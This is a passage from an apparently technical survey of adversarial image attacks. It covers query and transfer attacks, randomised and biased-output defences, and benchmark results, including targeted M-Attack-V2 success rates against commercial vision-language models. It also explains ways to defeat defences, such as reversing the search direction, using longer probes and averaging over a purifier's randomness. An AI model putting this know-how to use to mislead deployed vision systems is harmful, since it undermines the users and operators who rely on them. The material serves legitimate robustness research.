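An approach that needs fewer queries searches for the direction in which the victim's decision boundary is closest to the original image. One query can show whether a small turn brings the boundary closer, but not by how much. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, calculated that, with many perpendicular directions, losing this information reduces the expected squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients to about $2/\pi$, or 64%, of its value with exact slopes. They therefore use one query for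 each random direction, but several to measure the slope along each surrogate's gradient.

The table shows the average size of the change needed to mislead each victim after 10,000 queries in an untargeted attack. Smaller values are better for the attacker.

| Victim | No surrogate | One | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 4.75 | 2.16 | 1.98 | 1.61 |
| Swin Transformer | 9.90 | 9.63 | 4.90 | 2.58 |
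| GC ViT | 7.19 | 5.95 | 3.75 | 2.16 |

The first surrogate, a ResNet-50, more than halved the change needed to fool the ResNet-101, but it barely helped against the Swin Transformer until the attack added a transformer as a second surrogate. On the ResNet-101, the attack did better with one surrogate and 2,000 queries than with no surrogate and 5,000 queries.

Surrogates can also make an attack worse. In targeted attacks on another vision transformer, the method reduced the average change to 8.3 after 20,000 queries without surrogates, but only to 12.7 with two surrogates. This may be partly because a direction that leads to the target class in the victim need not lead there in the surrogate, so the attack has to aim for a substitute class when computing the surrogate's gradient.

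### Defences that randomise the answers

All these attacks rely on small differences between the victim model's answers, so a defender can disrupt them by adding randomness. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) adds Gaussian noise to every image the model receives. Other defences add noise to the output scores or the weights. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) adds it to the features inside the network.

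The effect on a paired estimate is easy to calculate. Let $\kappa$ be the variance of the noise in the difference between two paired answers, divided by the average square of the true difference. The expected squared cosine becomes

$$\cos^2 \approx \frac{n}{n+d(1+\kappa)}$$

so the attacker needs $1+\kappa$ times as many queries for the same accuracy. Suppose the true difference is typically 0.01 and each answer has noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The noise in the difference is then about 0.028, so $\kappa$ is 8. With 1,000 pairs, the cosine falls from 0.08 to 0.03, and it takes 9,000 pairs to restore it.

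The attacker can also repeat each query and average the answers. If the noise is independent, $m$ repeats divide $\kappa$ by $m$. But for estimating a gradient, it is better to use the same queries on new directions, because this averages out both the defender's noise and the sampling error. In the example, 9,000 different pairs give a cosine of 0.08, while 900 pairs repeated ten times give 0.06. Repeats are more useful in attacks that try one change at a time and keep it if the loss improves. With the same noise, a single comparison is correct about 64% of the time, and an average of ten about 87%.

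Longer probes reduce $\kappa$ without extra queries. If the defender adds input noise of width $\nu$ and the loss is roughly linear nearby, $\kappa$ is $\nu^2/(2w^2)$. With $\nu = 0.01$, increasing $w$ from 0.001 to 0.01 reduces $\kappa$ from 50 to 0.5. This agrees with the theoretical analysis by Qin and colleagues, who found that the defence's effectiveness depends on the ratio between the defender's noise and the attacker's. However, longer probes also increase the smoothing bias.

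A defence can therefore look strong against an attack with very short probes. When Cheng, Dong and colleagues attacked an Inception-v3 classifier that randomly resizes its inputs, NES succeeded on 23.2% of images, compared with 95.5% for the undefended classifier. They used the settings from their earlier tests, where the one-sided probes changed a typical pixel value by a few hundredths of a brightness level. P-RGF succeeded on 60.4% of images under the same defence, and on 82.3% with tiles. The surrogate's gradient contains none of the defender's noise, and tiles leave fewer values to estimate from the noisy answers.

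### What the defender loses

Random noise affects ordinary users as well as attackers. If an unaltered photograph lies close to a decision boundary, input noise can push it across and make the victim model mislabel it. More noise gives better protection but causes more of these errors. The defender could average several noisy answers to avoid the errors, but each query would then also give an attacker a more accurate answer.

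Researchers generally describe the loss of accuracy as small. Byun, Go and Kim (2021) report in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that adding a little noise to the input defended against eight attacks and almost preserved accuracy. Qin and colleagues fine-tune the classifier on noisy images so that it tolerates more noise.

In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) multiply all the class scores by the same random positive number before converting them to probabilities. This changes the probabilities but never which class comes first. For example, if two classes have scores of 2 and 1, the probability of the first is 73%. Halving the scores lowers it to 62%, and doubling them raises it to 88%. These changes hide the tiny differences a probe produces. The defence makes confidence scores less reliable for users and, as Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge,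 does nothing against label-only attacks.

### Expectation over transformation

To evaluate a randomised defence fairly, researchers need to separate real robustness from noisy gradients. The standard method is expectation over transformation (EOT), which attacks the average loss over the defender's random choices. If the defender applies a random transformation $t$ to the image, then

$$\nabla_x E_t\big[J(t(x),y)\big] = E_t\big[\nabla_x J(t(x),y)\big]$$

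For defences that randomly transform their inputs, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends that the evaluator draw several transformations at each attack step, compute a gradient through each and average the gradients. The evaluator has full access to the model, so there is no surrogate bias, and the remaining error falls as the number of draws grows. If a defence resists an attack with one draw per step but fails against an attack with 50, most of its apparent robustness came from gradient noise.

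The number of draws should therefore increase until the success rate stops rising. Sitawarin and colleagues also measured the noise directly, by counting how many signs in each single-draw gradient matched those of the average. Momentum can also do some of the averaging. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) combined momentum with EOT, which worked better against two randomised defences than momentum alone.

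In a black-box test, the evaluator averages repeated answers instead of gradients. Dashtbani and colleagues tested their defence this way and found that it held up better than other randomised defences and made the attack require considerably more queries. The attack is still possible, however. In the two-class example, the average probability over all the random scales still falls whenever the gap between the two scores narrows, so enough queries would reveal the right direction.

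### Biased answers instead of noisy ones

Because attackers can average out noise, some defenders bias the model's answers instead. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) alter the returned probabilities so that their gradient points as far as possible from the true one. The top label stays the same, and the total change to the probabilities cannot exceed a limit $\xi$. The altered answers are deterministic, so repeating a query gives the attacker no new information.

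Javeri and colleagues report that the defence greatly reduces attack success without reducing accuracy. They also say that it provably slows attacks that estimate gradients, but their theorem gives only an upper limit on how far such an attack remains from convergence. The defence raises this limit, which does not prove that the attack becomes slower.

Deterministic answers also have a weakness, because an attacker who works out the pattern can correct for it. An earlier defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), reshapes the loss in a fixed way. One version reverses the slope of the loss, so the attacker can step in the opposite direction. Another makes the loss rise and fall in waves, which Dashtbani and colleagues overcame by reversing the search direction whenever progress stalled. This raised attack success by more than 35%.

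The limit $\xi$ is another weakness. The defence can change the gap between the top two probabilities by at most $\xi$ at any image, so it can distort a comparison between two images by at most $2\xi$. If $\xi$ is 0.1, any step that truly narrows the gap by more than 0.2 will still appear to narrow it. The defence can therefore make the results of short probes completely misleading, but it cannot hide large improvements, which an attacker might find with longer probes or by starting from an image computed on a surrogate.

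## When denoising improves transfer

The best evidence on whether denoising improves transfer comes from tests that run many attacks on the same victim models with the same settings. The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues does this for image classifiers. It alters 1,000 photographs using a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps, then tests them on 13 models: the surrogate itself, seven other ordinary classifiers and five defended ones.

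The table gives the results for five attacks. The gradient counts assume the number of neighbours in each method's original paper.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Published average | Average without the surrogate | Adversarially trained victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 30.3% | 28.7% | 40.0% |
| I-FGSM | 10 | 27.7% | 21.7% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM (momentum) | 10 | 38.3% | 33.1% | 40.6% |
| Variance tuning | 210 | 52.7% | 48.8% | 41.9% |
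| Gradient relevance attack | 210 | 67.9% | 65.4% | 49.7% |

The published averages include the surrogate, which all four iterative attacks misled on more than 97% of images. Excluding it widens the differences between the attacks. The gradient relevance attack then has three times the average success rate of I-FGSM, although it misled the surrogate slightly less often.

The benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the amount of computation. Momentum needs no extra gradients, so its gain of 11 points over I-FGSM is a fair comparison. The gradient relevance attack's gain of 17 points over variance tuning is fair too, although that attack also samples a wider neighbourhood and shrinks its steps. Variance tuning's gain over momentum took 21 times as many gradients, and the benchmark has no momentum attack that uses that many gradients in another way.

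Gains against the adversarially trained victim are small. Momentum and variance tuning raised the success rate by only one to two points over I-FGSM's 39.7%, and the gradient relevance attack raised it by ten. Much of that 39.7% may not be due to the attack, because the benchmark counts every wrong label, including any the victim would have given the unaltered photograph. The targeted results support this reading, since all but one of those attacks obtained the chosen label from this victim on at most 0.3% of images.

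### Gains that come from more noise

Randomly resizing and padding the image at each step makes the gradient noisier, but adding this to the momentum attack raised the benchmark's published average success rate from 38.3% to 49.6%. The rate improved on 11 of the 12 models other than the surrogate. This is the opposite of what we would expect from a simple account of denoising. Each step still used a single view, so the attack computed no more gradients than plain momentum with which to average out the added noise. The random views must have improved the mean gradient enough to outweigh that noise.

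A related attack averages the gradients of several differently resized copies, and its average was 68.1%. We would expect this pattern if random views reduce bias and averaging then removes the variance they add. But the two attacks also differ in how they resize the image and how much computation they use, so the further gain of 18.5 points can't be attributed to averaging alone.

Blurring the gradient can remove noise for one victim but useful signal for another. It barely changed the overall average success rate, which was 38.3% with momentum alone and 38.8% with the blur. But it raised success from 13.3% to 32.3% against a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, and lowered it from 28.1% to 19.0% on the Swin Transformer. In all, it helped on four of the five defended models and hurt on three of the four vision transformers.

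Better optimisation alone did little to improve transfer. One attack replaces the sign step, which fails to converge, with adaptive step sizes, and averaged 39.9%. Another uses Adam and averaged 36.3%, slightly below ordinary momentum. Wang and colleagues note that several attacks published after variance tuning perform worse than it does, which they attribute to unfair comparisons in the original papers.

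### Pitfalls in comparing attacks

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and examined how such comparisons go wrong. One problem is that papers usually give every attack the same number of steps, although one attack's steps can take much longer than another's.

One study compared a momentum attack that uses one random view per step with an attack that averages over several transformed copies. In targeted attacks on a DenseNet, the averaging attack did slightly better after the same number of steps. But the single-view attack was nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had the same running time. Its success rate rose from below 20% after 40 steps to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough. Taking more steps can therefore provide part of the benefit of averaging within each step.

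This seems to conflict with the finding by Tao and colleagues that I-FGSM transfers worse after 20 steps than after two. The random views probably explain the difference. Extra steps with a fixed view fit the same surrogate loss more closely, whereas each extra step with random views samples a new one, so a longer attack averages over more views. In the 2018 competition, 1,000 steps helped the attack with random views far more than the one with a fixed view, which fits this explanation.

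An attacker also cannot tell from the surrogate when to stop. Suya and colleagues found that attacks misled the surrogates on all images almost immediately, while success on the victim kept rising for much longer. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success peaked after about ten steps, although the surrogate loss kept increasing. If researchers stop every attack at an arbitrary step, they may measure one attack near its peak success and another well before its peak.

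Differences between attacks are also harder to see in easy tests. Most attacks in the review came close to 100% success on ordinary victims with a generous budget, but the best and worst differed by about 30 points against the adversarially trained victim. The ranking also changed between victims. An attack that combines momentum with averaging over copies did well in most tests, but variance tuning beat it on another adversarially trained network.

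When attacks are compared, unequal access to surrogates can matter more than any of this. One query attack used four surrogates to choose its directions and needed an average of 1,242 queries, compared with 2,317 for an attack that tries random changes without a surrogate. Suya and colleagues gave the second attack the same four surrogates by starting it from images that already misled those surrogates, and it then needed 117 queries. The first attack's apparent advantage had come from having surrogates, not from using them better.

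Wang and colleagues warn that some studies test images with fractional pixel values, although real image files store whole numbers. They recommend saving each altered image in a standard format before testing it, so that the result includes any loss from rounding.

### M-Attack-V2 on commercial models

Evidence on current vision-language models comes mainly from the M-Attack-V2 paper. The table compares M-Attack-V2 with M-Attack over 300 steps at a budget of 16.

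| Victim | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% |

A success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points with 100 image pairs and 1.6 points with 1,000, so the larger test settles the ranking. On GPT-6 Astra, the 25-point gain is about twelve times its standard error. Jia and colleagues, who developed a rival attack, found the same ranking in their tests.

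The size of the gain is less certain. On GPT-6 Luna, it was 52 points in the small test but 29 in the large one. The gain also depends on what counts as success. When Zhao and colleagues required the answer to match every keyword for the target image, the rates on GPT-6 Astra in the large test were only 7% for M-Attack and 18% for M-Attack-V2, a gain of 11 points.

Denoising adds little against victim models that M-Attack already misleads nearly every time. This is clearest in tests with unusual source images. On chest X-rays, M-Attack-V2 raised the success rate on Claude 3.7 from 31% to 83%, but it changed the rate by at most five points on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, where M-Attack already exceeded 90%.

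### How much of the gain is denoising

M-Attack-V2 differs from M-Attack in its surrogates, target images, update rule, step size and number of crops per step. When both attacks used a step size of 1, M-Attack succeeded on 35% of pairs on GPT-6 Astra and M-Attack-V2 on 70%, so longer steps are not the main cause of the difference.

Another possibility is that M-Attack-V2 transfers better because it changes the image more. Both attacks have the same cap, but M-Attack-V2 changes each pixel value by about 9.7 brightness levels on average, compared with 7.7 for M-Attack. Results at smaller caps help test this. Each cell gives M-Attack's success rate first and M-Attack-V2's second.

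| Victim | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4%, 13% | 23%, 44% | 40%, 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8%, 20% | 18%, 51% | 40%, 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6%, 19% | 12%, 49% | 24%, 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9%, 20% | 47%, 69% | 88%, 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | 24%, 57% | 75%, 98% | 95%, 100% |

With a budget of 8, M-Attack-V2 changed pixel values by about 6 levels on average, while M-Attack with a budget of 16 changed them by about 8. M-Attack-V2 still did better on all three GPT-6 models, so the direction of its changes must be better. Its improvements helped the attacker at least as much as doubling the budget on those models, but less than doubling it on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

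Heavy computation alone is not enough either. An older attack, SSA-CWA, took 546 seconds per image in the paper's timing test, about 25 times as long as M-Attack, but succeeded on only 11% to 13% of pairs on the GPT-6 models.

The ablation comes closer to isolating the parts of M-Attack-V2, because the surrogates stay the same throughout.

| Version | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Full M-Attack-V2 | 58% | 68% |
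| Without crop averaging | 44% | 57% |
| Without crop averaging and auxiliary targets | 32% | 49% |
| Without Patch Momentum | 46% | 70% |

The version without crop averaging and auxiliary targets keeps the new surrogates and Patch Momentum. It beat M-Attack by only eight or nine points on these models, so most of the improvement here came from the two missing parts.

With 100 pairs, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 7 points if their errors are independent. Removing crop averaging lowered the average score across the two victims by 12.5 points, with a standard error of about 5, which is reasonable evidence of a real effect. Removing Patch Momentum lowered the score by 12 points on GPT-6 Luna and raised it by 2 on GPT-6 Astra. The average drop is 5 points, again with a standard error of about 5, which is compatible with Patch Momentum helping moderately on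 both models or not at all.

Even these errors may be too small, because they mostly reflect which image pairs are in the sample and do not cover differences between runs. On GPT-6 Luna, the full attack's results in the ablation and in the main comparison differ by 18 points, which is more than the effect of removing crop averaging.

The ablation also does not show whether ten crops per step are the best use of the computation. Removing crop averaging cuts the total number of crops from 3,000 to 300, and Zhao and colleagues did not test a single-crop attack with 3,000 steps. Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison for classifiers, and averaging over neighbours did clearly better with the same number of gradients.

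### What survives a defence

If denoising the gradient finds directions that depend less on fine details of the image, its benefit should survive some image processing. Zhao and colleagues tested this on older victim models with JPEG compression and with diffusion purification. Purification adds random noise to the image, then reconstructs a clean image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. A stronger setting adds more noise, which hides more of the adversarial change but also more of the original image. The table again lists M-Attack first and M-Attack-V2 second.

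| Defence | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 91%, 97% | 34%, 68% | 76%, 82% |
| Weaker purification | 43%, 72% | 10%, 20% | 32%, 56% |
| Stronger purification | 4%, 7% | 2%, 6% | 5%, 8% |

M-Attack-V2 kept its advantage under compression and weaker purification. Weaker purification widened the gap on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, probably because both attacks had success rates close to 100% without a defence. Under stronger purification, both attacks almost always failed, and the remaining differences of three or four points are within sampling error.

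Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the purifier's stronger setting comes close to generating a new image. They do not report how well the victim models describe unaltered photographs after purification at this setting, so its effect on ordinary users is unknown. Neither attack accounted for the purifier, which might be less protective against an attack that averages gradients over its random choices, as in expectation over transformation.

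### Cases where denoising does little

Denoising fails most clearly when the mean gradient points in the wrong direction, for example in targeted attacks on classifiers. In the paper on reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), Qin and colleagues ran several standard attacks for 400 steps on 1,000 images, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives the targeted success rates without RAP.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
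|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 4.5% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Momentum | 6.3% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Blurred gradient | 7.2% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Random resizing and padding | 62.6% | 57.2% | 1.5% |
| Copies at several brightness scales | 30.0% | 9.5% | 1.8% |
| Mixing in other photographs | 54.6% | 26.0% | 5.8% |
| Momentum, blur and random resizing | 74.9% | 62.8% | 10.9% |

On Inception-v3, neither momentum nor the blur improved on I-FGSM's 0.1% success rate, while the three methods that change the surrogate's input reached 1.5% to 5.8%. Random resizing needs only one gradient per step, as momentum does, so its advantage does not come from extra computation. On DenseNet-121, random resizing raised the success rate by 58 points, compared with two points for momentum.

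Momentum and blurring became useful once the attack used random views. Together they raised the success rate on Inception-v3 from 1.5% to 10.9%, although neither had helped there alone. A plausible explanation is that the random views gave the attack a mean gradient that partly matched the victim model's, plus a lot of noise that momentum and blurring could remove. The test does not separate the effects of the two methods.

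Even this combination rarely worked against a different kind of model. It made a vision transformer output the chosen label on 0.4% of images. Adding RAP raised this only to 1.7%, although it raised the rate on Inception-v3 from 10.9% to 33.2%.

Steadier updates can even be a sign of failure. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2020) describes an effect called "noise curing". The "noise" here is the adversarial change itself, and "curing" means hardening. As the surrogate becomes confident in the target label, the gradient of the usual loss shrinks, so new gradients add little to the momentum and successive updates become nearly identical. Suppose a pixel's gradients are +4, +1, −0.5 and −0.5. Their running sum is +4, +5, +4.5 and +4, so the pixel keeps moving up although the last two gradients point down. Dividing each gradient by its overall size, as MI-FGSM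 does, should weaken this effect.

Their remedy replaces the usual loss with one whose gradient does not fade in this way, and adds a term that pushes the image away from its true label. In targeted tests by Wang and colleagues, this attack succeeded on every image against the surrogate, but on an average of only 4.3% of images against the other 12 models. A simpler attack, which directly raises the surrogate's score for the target label, succeeded on 57.2% of images against the surrogate and an average of 11.2% against the others. Restoring the gradient's strength therefore does not ensure that its direction is useful for attacking the victim model.

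Universal perturbations, which must work on many source images, raise a related problem. A small batch of images gives a noisy gradient, while a large batch gives a steadier one that can lead the attack to a poor local optimum. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposes stochastic gradient aggregation, which takes several trial steps on small batches, adds up their gradients and uses the total for one real update. The total is less noisy than the gradient from a single small batch, but it still draws on gradients from several different points. This method resembles the inner loop that Xiong and colleagues use with several surrogates, but it randomly selects images instead of models.

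### Conditions for better transfer

These cases fit the formula derived earlier for averaging. Let $c$ be the cosine between the mean gradient $\mu$ and the victim's gradient $v$, and let $r$ be the squared signal-to-noise ratio of one gradient. If the noise is unrelated to $v$, an average of $K$ independent gradients has a cosine with $v$ of about

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{r}{r+1/K}}$$

The square root depends on noise, and $c$ depends on bias. Because the two multiply, improving one helps little while the other is close to zero.

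| Case | $c$ | $r$ | One gradient | Average of ten | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy gradient, partly shared mean | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Clean gradient, partly shared mean | 0.3 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Noisy gradient, mean hardly shared | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

**Denoising improves transfer only when noise is the main obstacle.** Averaging ten gradients nearly triples the cosine in the top row but raises it by only a fifth in the middle row. Noise is probably the main obstacle for M-Attack, as in the top row, since its successive gradients are almost perpendicular. Noise also matters less over many small steps, which may be why Patch Momentum has no clear effect when added to ten crops and 300 steps.

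**The surrogate's and victim's mean gradients must partly align.** In the bottom row, averaging also triples the cosine, but it is still too small to be useful. The targeted attacks on Inception-v3 follow this pattern until they include random views. Adding different surrogates is another way to raise $c$, as in the M-Attack-V2 tests with two encoders of other kinds.

**The attack has to keep the image variation that makes its mean gradient useful.** The easiest way to remove noise is to stop varying the image, but this usually lowers $c$, as in the earlier comparison of whole images with random crops. Successive gradients agree more for the whole image, so an attacker who judged the methods by that agreement would choose it despite its lower $c$.

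The formula describes one step at one image. It accounts only for the step's direction, not for how far the attack can move or how large a change it takes to alter the victim's output. If the victim already gives the answer the attacker wants nearly every time, raising the cosine cannot noticeably improve the success rate.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Existing comparisons change variance, computation and bias at the same time. A cleaner experiment would use research models with available weights as victims, so that researchers could measure the victims' gradients without letting the attack use them. It would keep the same surrogates, budget and unaltered target image in every version.

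To change the variance alone, the attack could compute ten crop gradients at every step, take their average $\bar g$, pick one of the ten at random as $g_j$, and follow

$$\hat g(s) = \bar g + s\,(g_j - \bar g)$$

where $s$ is a number from 0 to 1. At $s = 0$ this is the ordinary average, and at $s = 1$ it is the gradient of a single crop. Its mean is $\mu$ for every $s$, because both $g_j$ and $\bar g$ have that mean. For independent crops, the difference $g_j - \bar g$ is uncorrelated with $\bar g$, so the two variances add up:

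$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g(s)) = \frac{\sigma^2}{10} + \frac{9}{10}\,s^2\sigma^2$$

The variance is $0.1\sigma^2$ at $s = 0$, $0.325\sigma^2$ at $s = 0.5$ and $\sigma^2$ at $s = 1$. Every version computes the same ten gradients per step, so if transfer falls steadily as $s$ increases, the benefit comes from lower variance. The average update length would have to be the same in every version, because Adam takes shorter steps when gradients are noisy and a noisier version would otherwise change the image less.

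A different comparison would test whether averaging crops within a step helps beyond the extra computation it requires. One version of the attack would use ten crops per step for 300 steps, and the other would use one crop per step for 3,000 steps, each a tenth the size. Both process 3,000 crops and can move a pixel equally far. If they transfer equally well, the benefit comes from processing more crops, whether the attack averages them before each step or over many steps. If the first transfers better, averaging within a step has a benefit of its own, for example because it happens before the update rule discards information about the gradient's size.

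Bias can be measured directly on the research victims. At a given image, the attacker's method supplies two independent gradient averages, $\hat g$ and $\hat g'$. As before, the product $\hat g\cdot\hat g'$ averages $\|\mu\|^2$, while $\hat g\cdot v$ averages $\mu\cdot v$. This gives the cosine between the mean gradient and the victim's gradient without the effect of noise:

$$c = \frac{E[\hat g\cdot v]}{\|v\|\,\sqrt{E[\hat g\cdot\hat g']}}$$

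Suppose $v$ has length 1, $\hat g\cdot v$ averages 0.06 and $\hat g\cdot\hat g'$ averages 0.04. Then $c = 0.06/\sqrt{0.04} = 0.3$. If the noise gives $\hat g$ a typical length of 0.49, the ordinary cosine would be only 0.12. Researchers could calculate $c$ for whole images, crops, blurred gradients and different sets of surrogates. A method reduces bias if it raises $c$, and noise if it raises only the ordinary cosine.

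The experiment needs many image pairs to detect small differences. With 100 pairs per version and success rates near 50%, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 20 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point difference with the same probability takes about 1,600 pairs per version if each version is tested on separate pairs. If both versions are tested on the same pairs and their outcomes differ on a fifth of them, about 600 pairs are enough. Each version should also run several times with new random crops, because the two results for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna differ by more than most of the effects the experiment is meant to measure.
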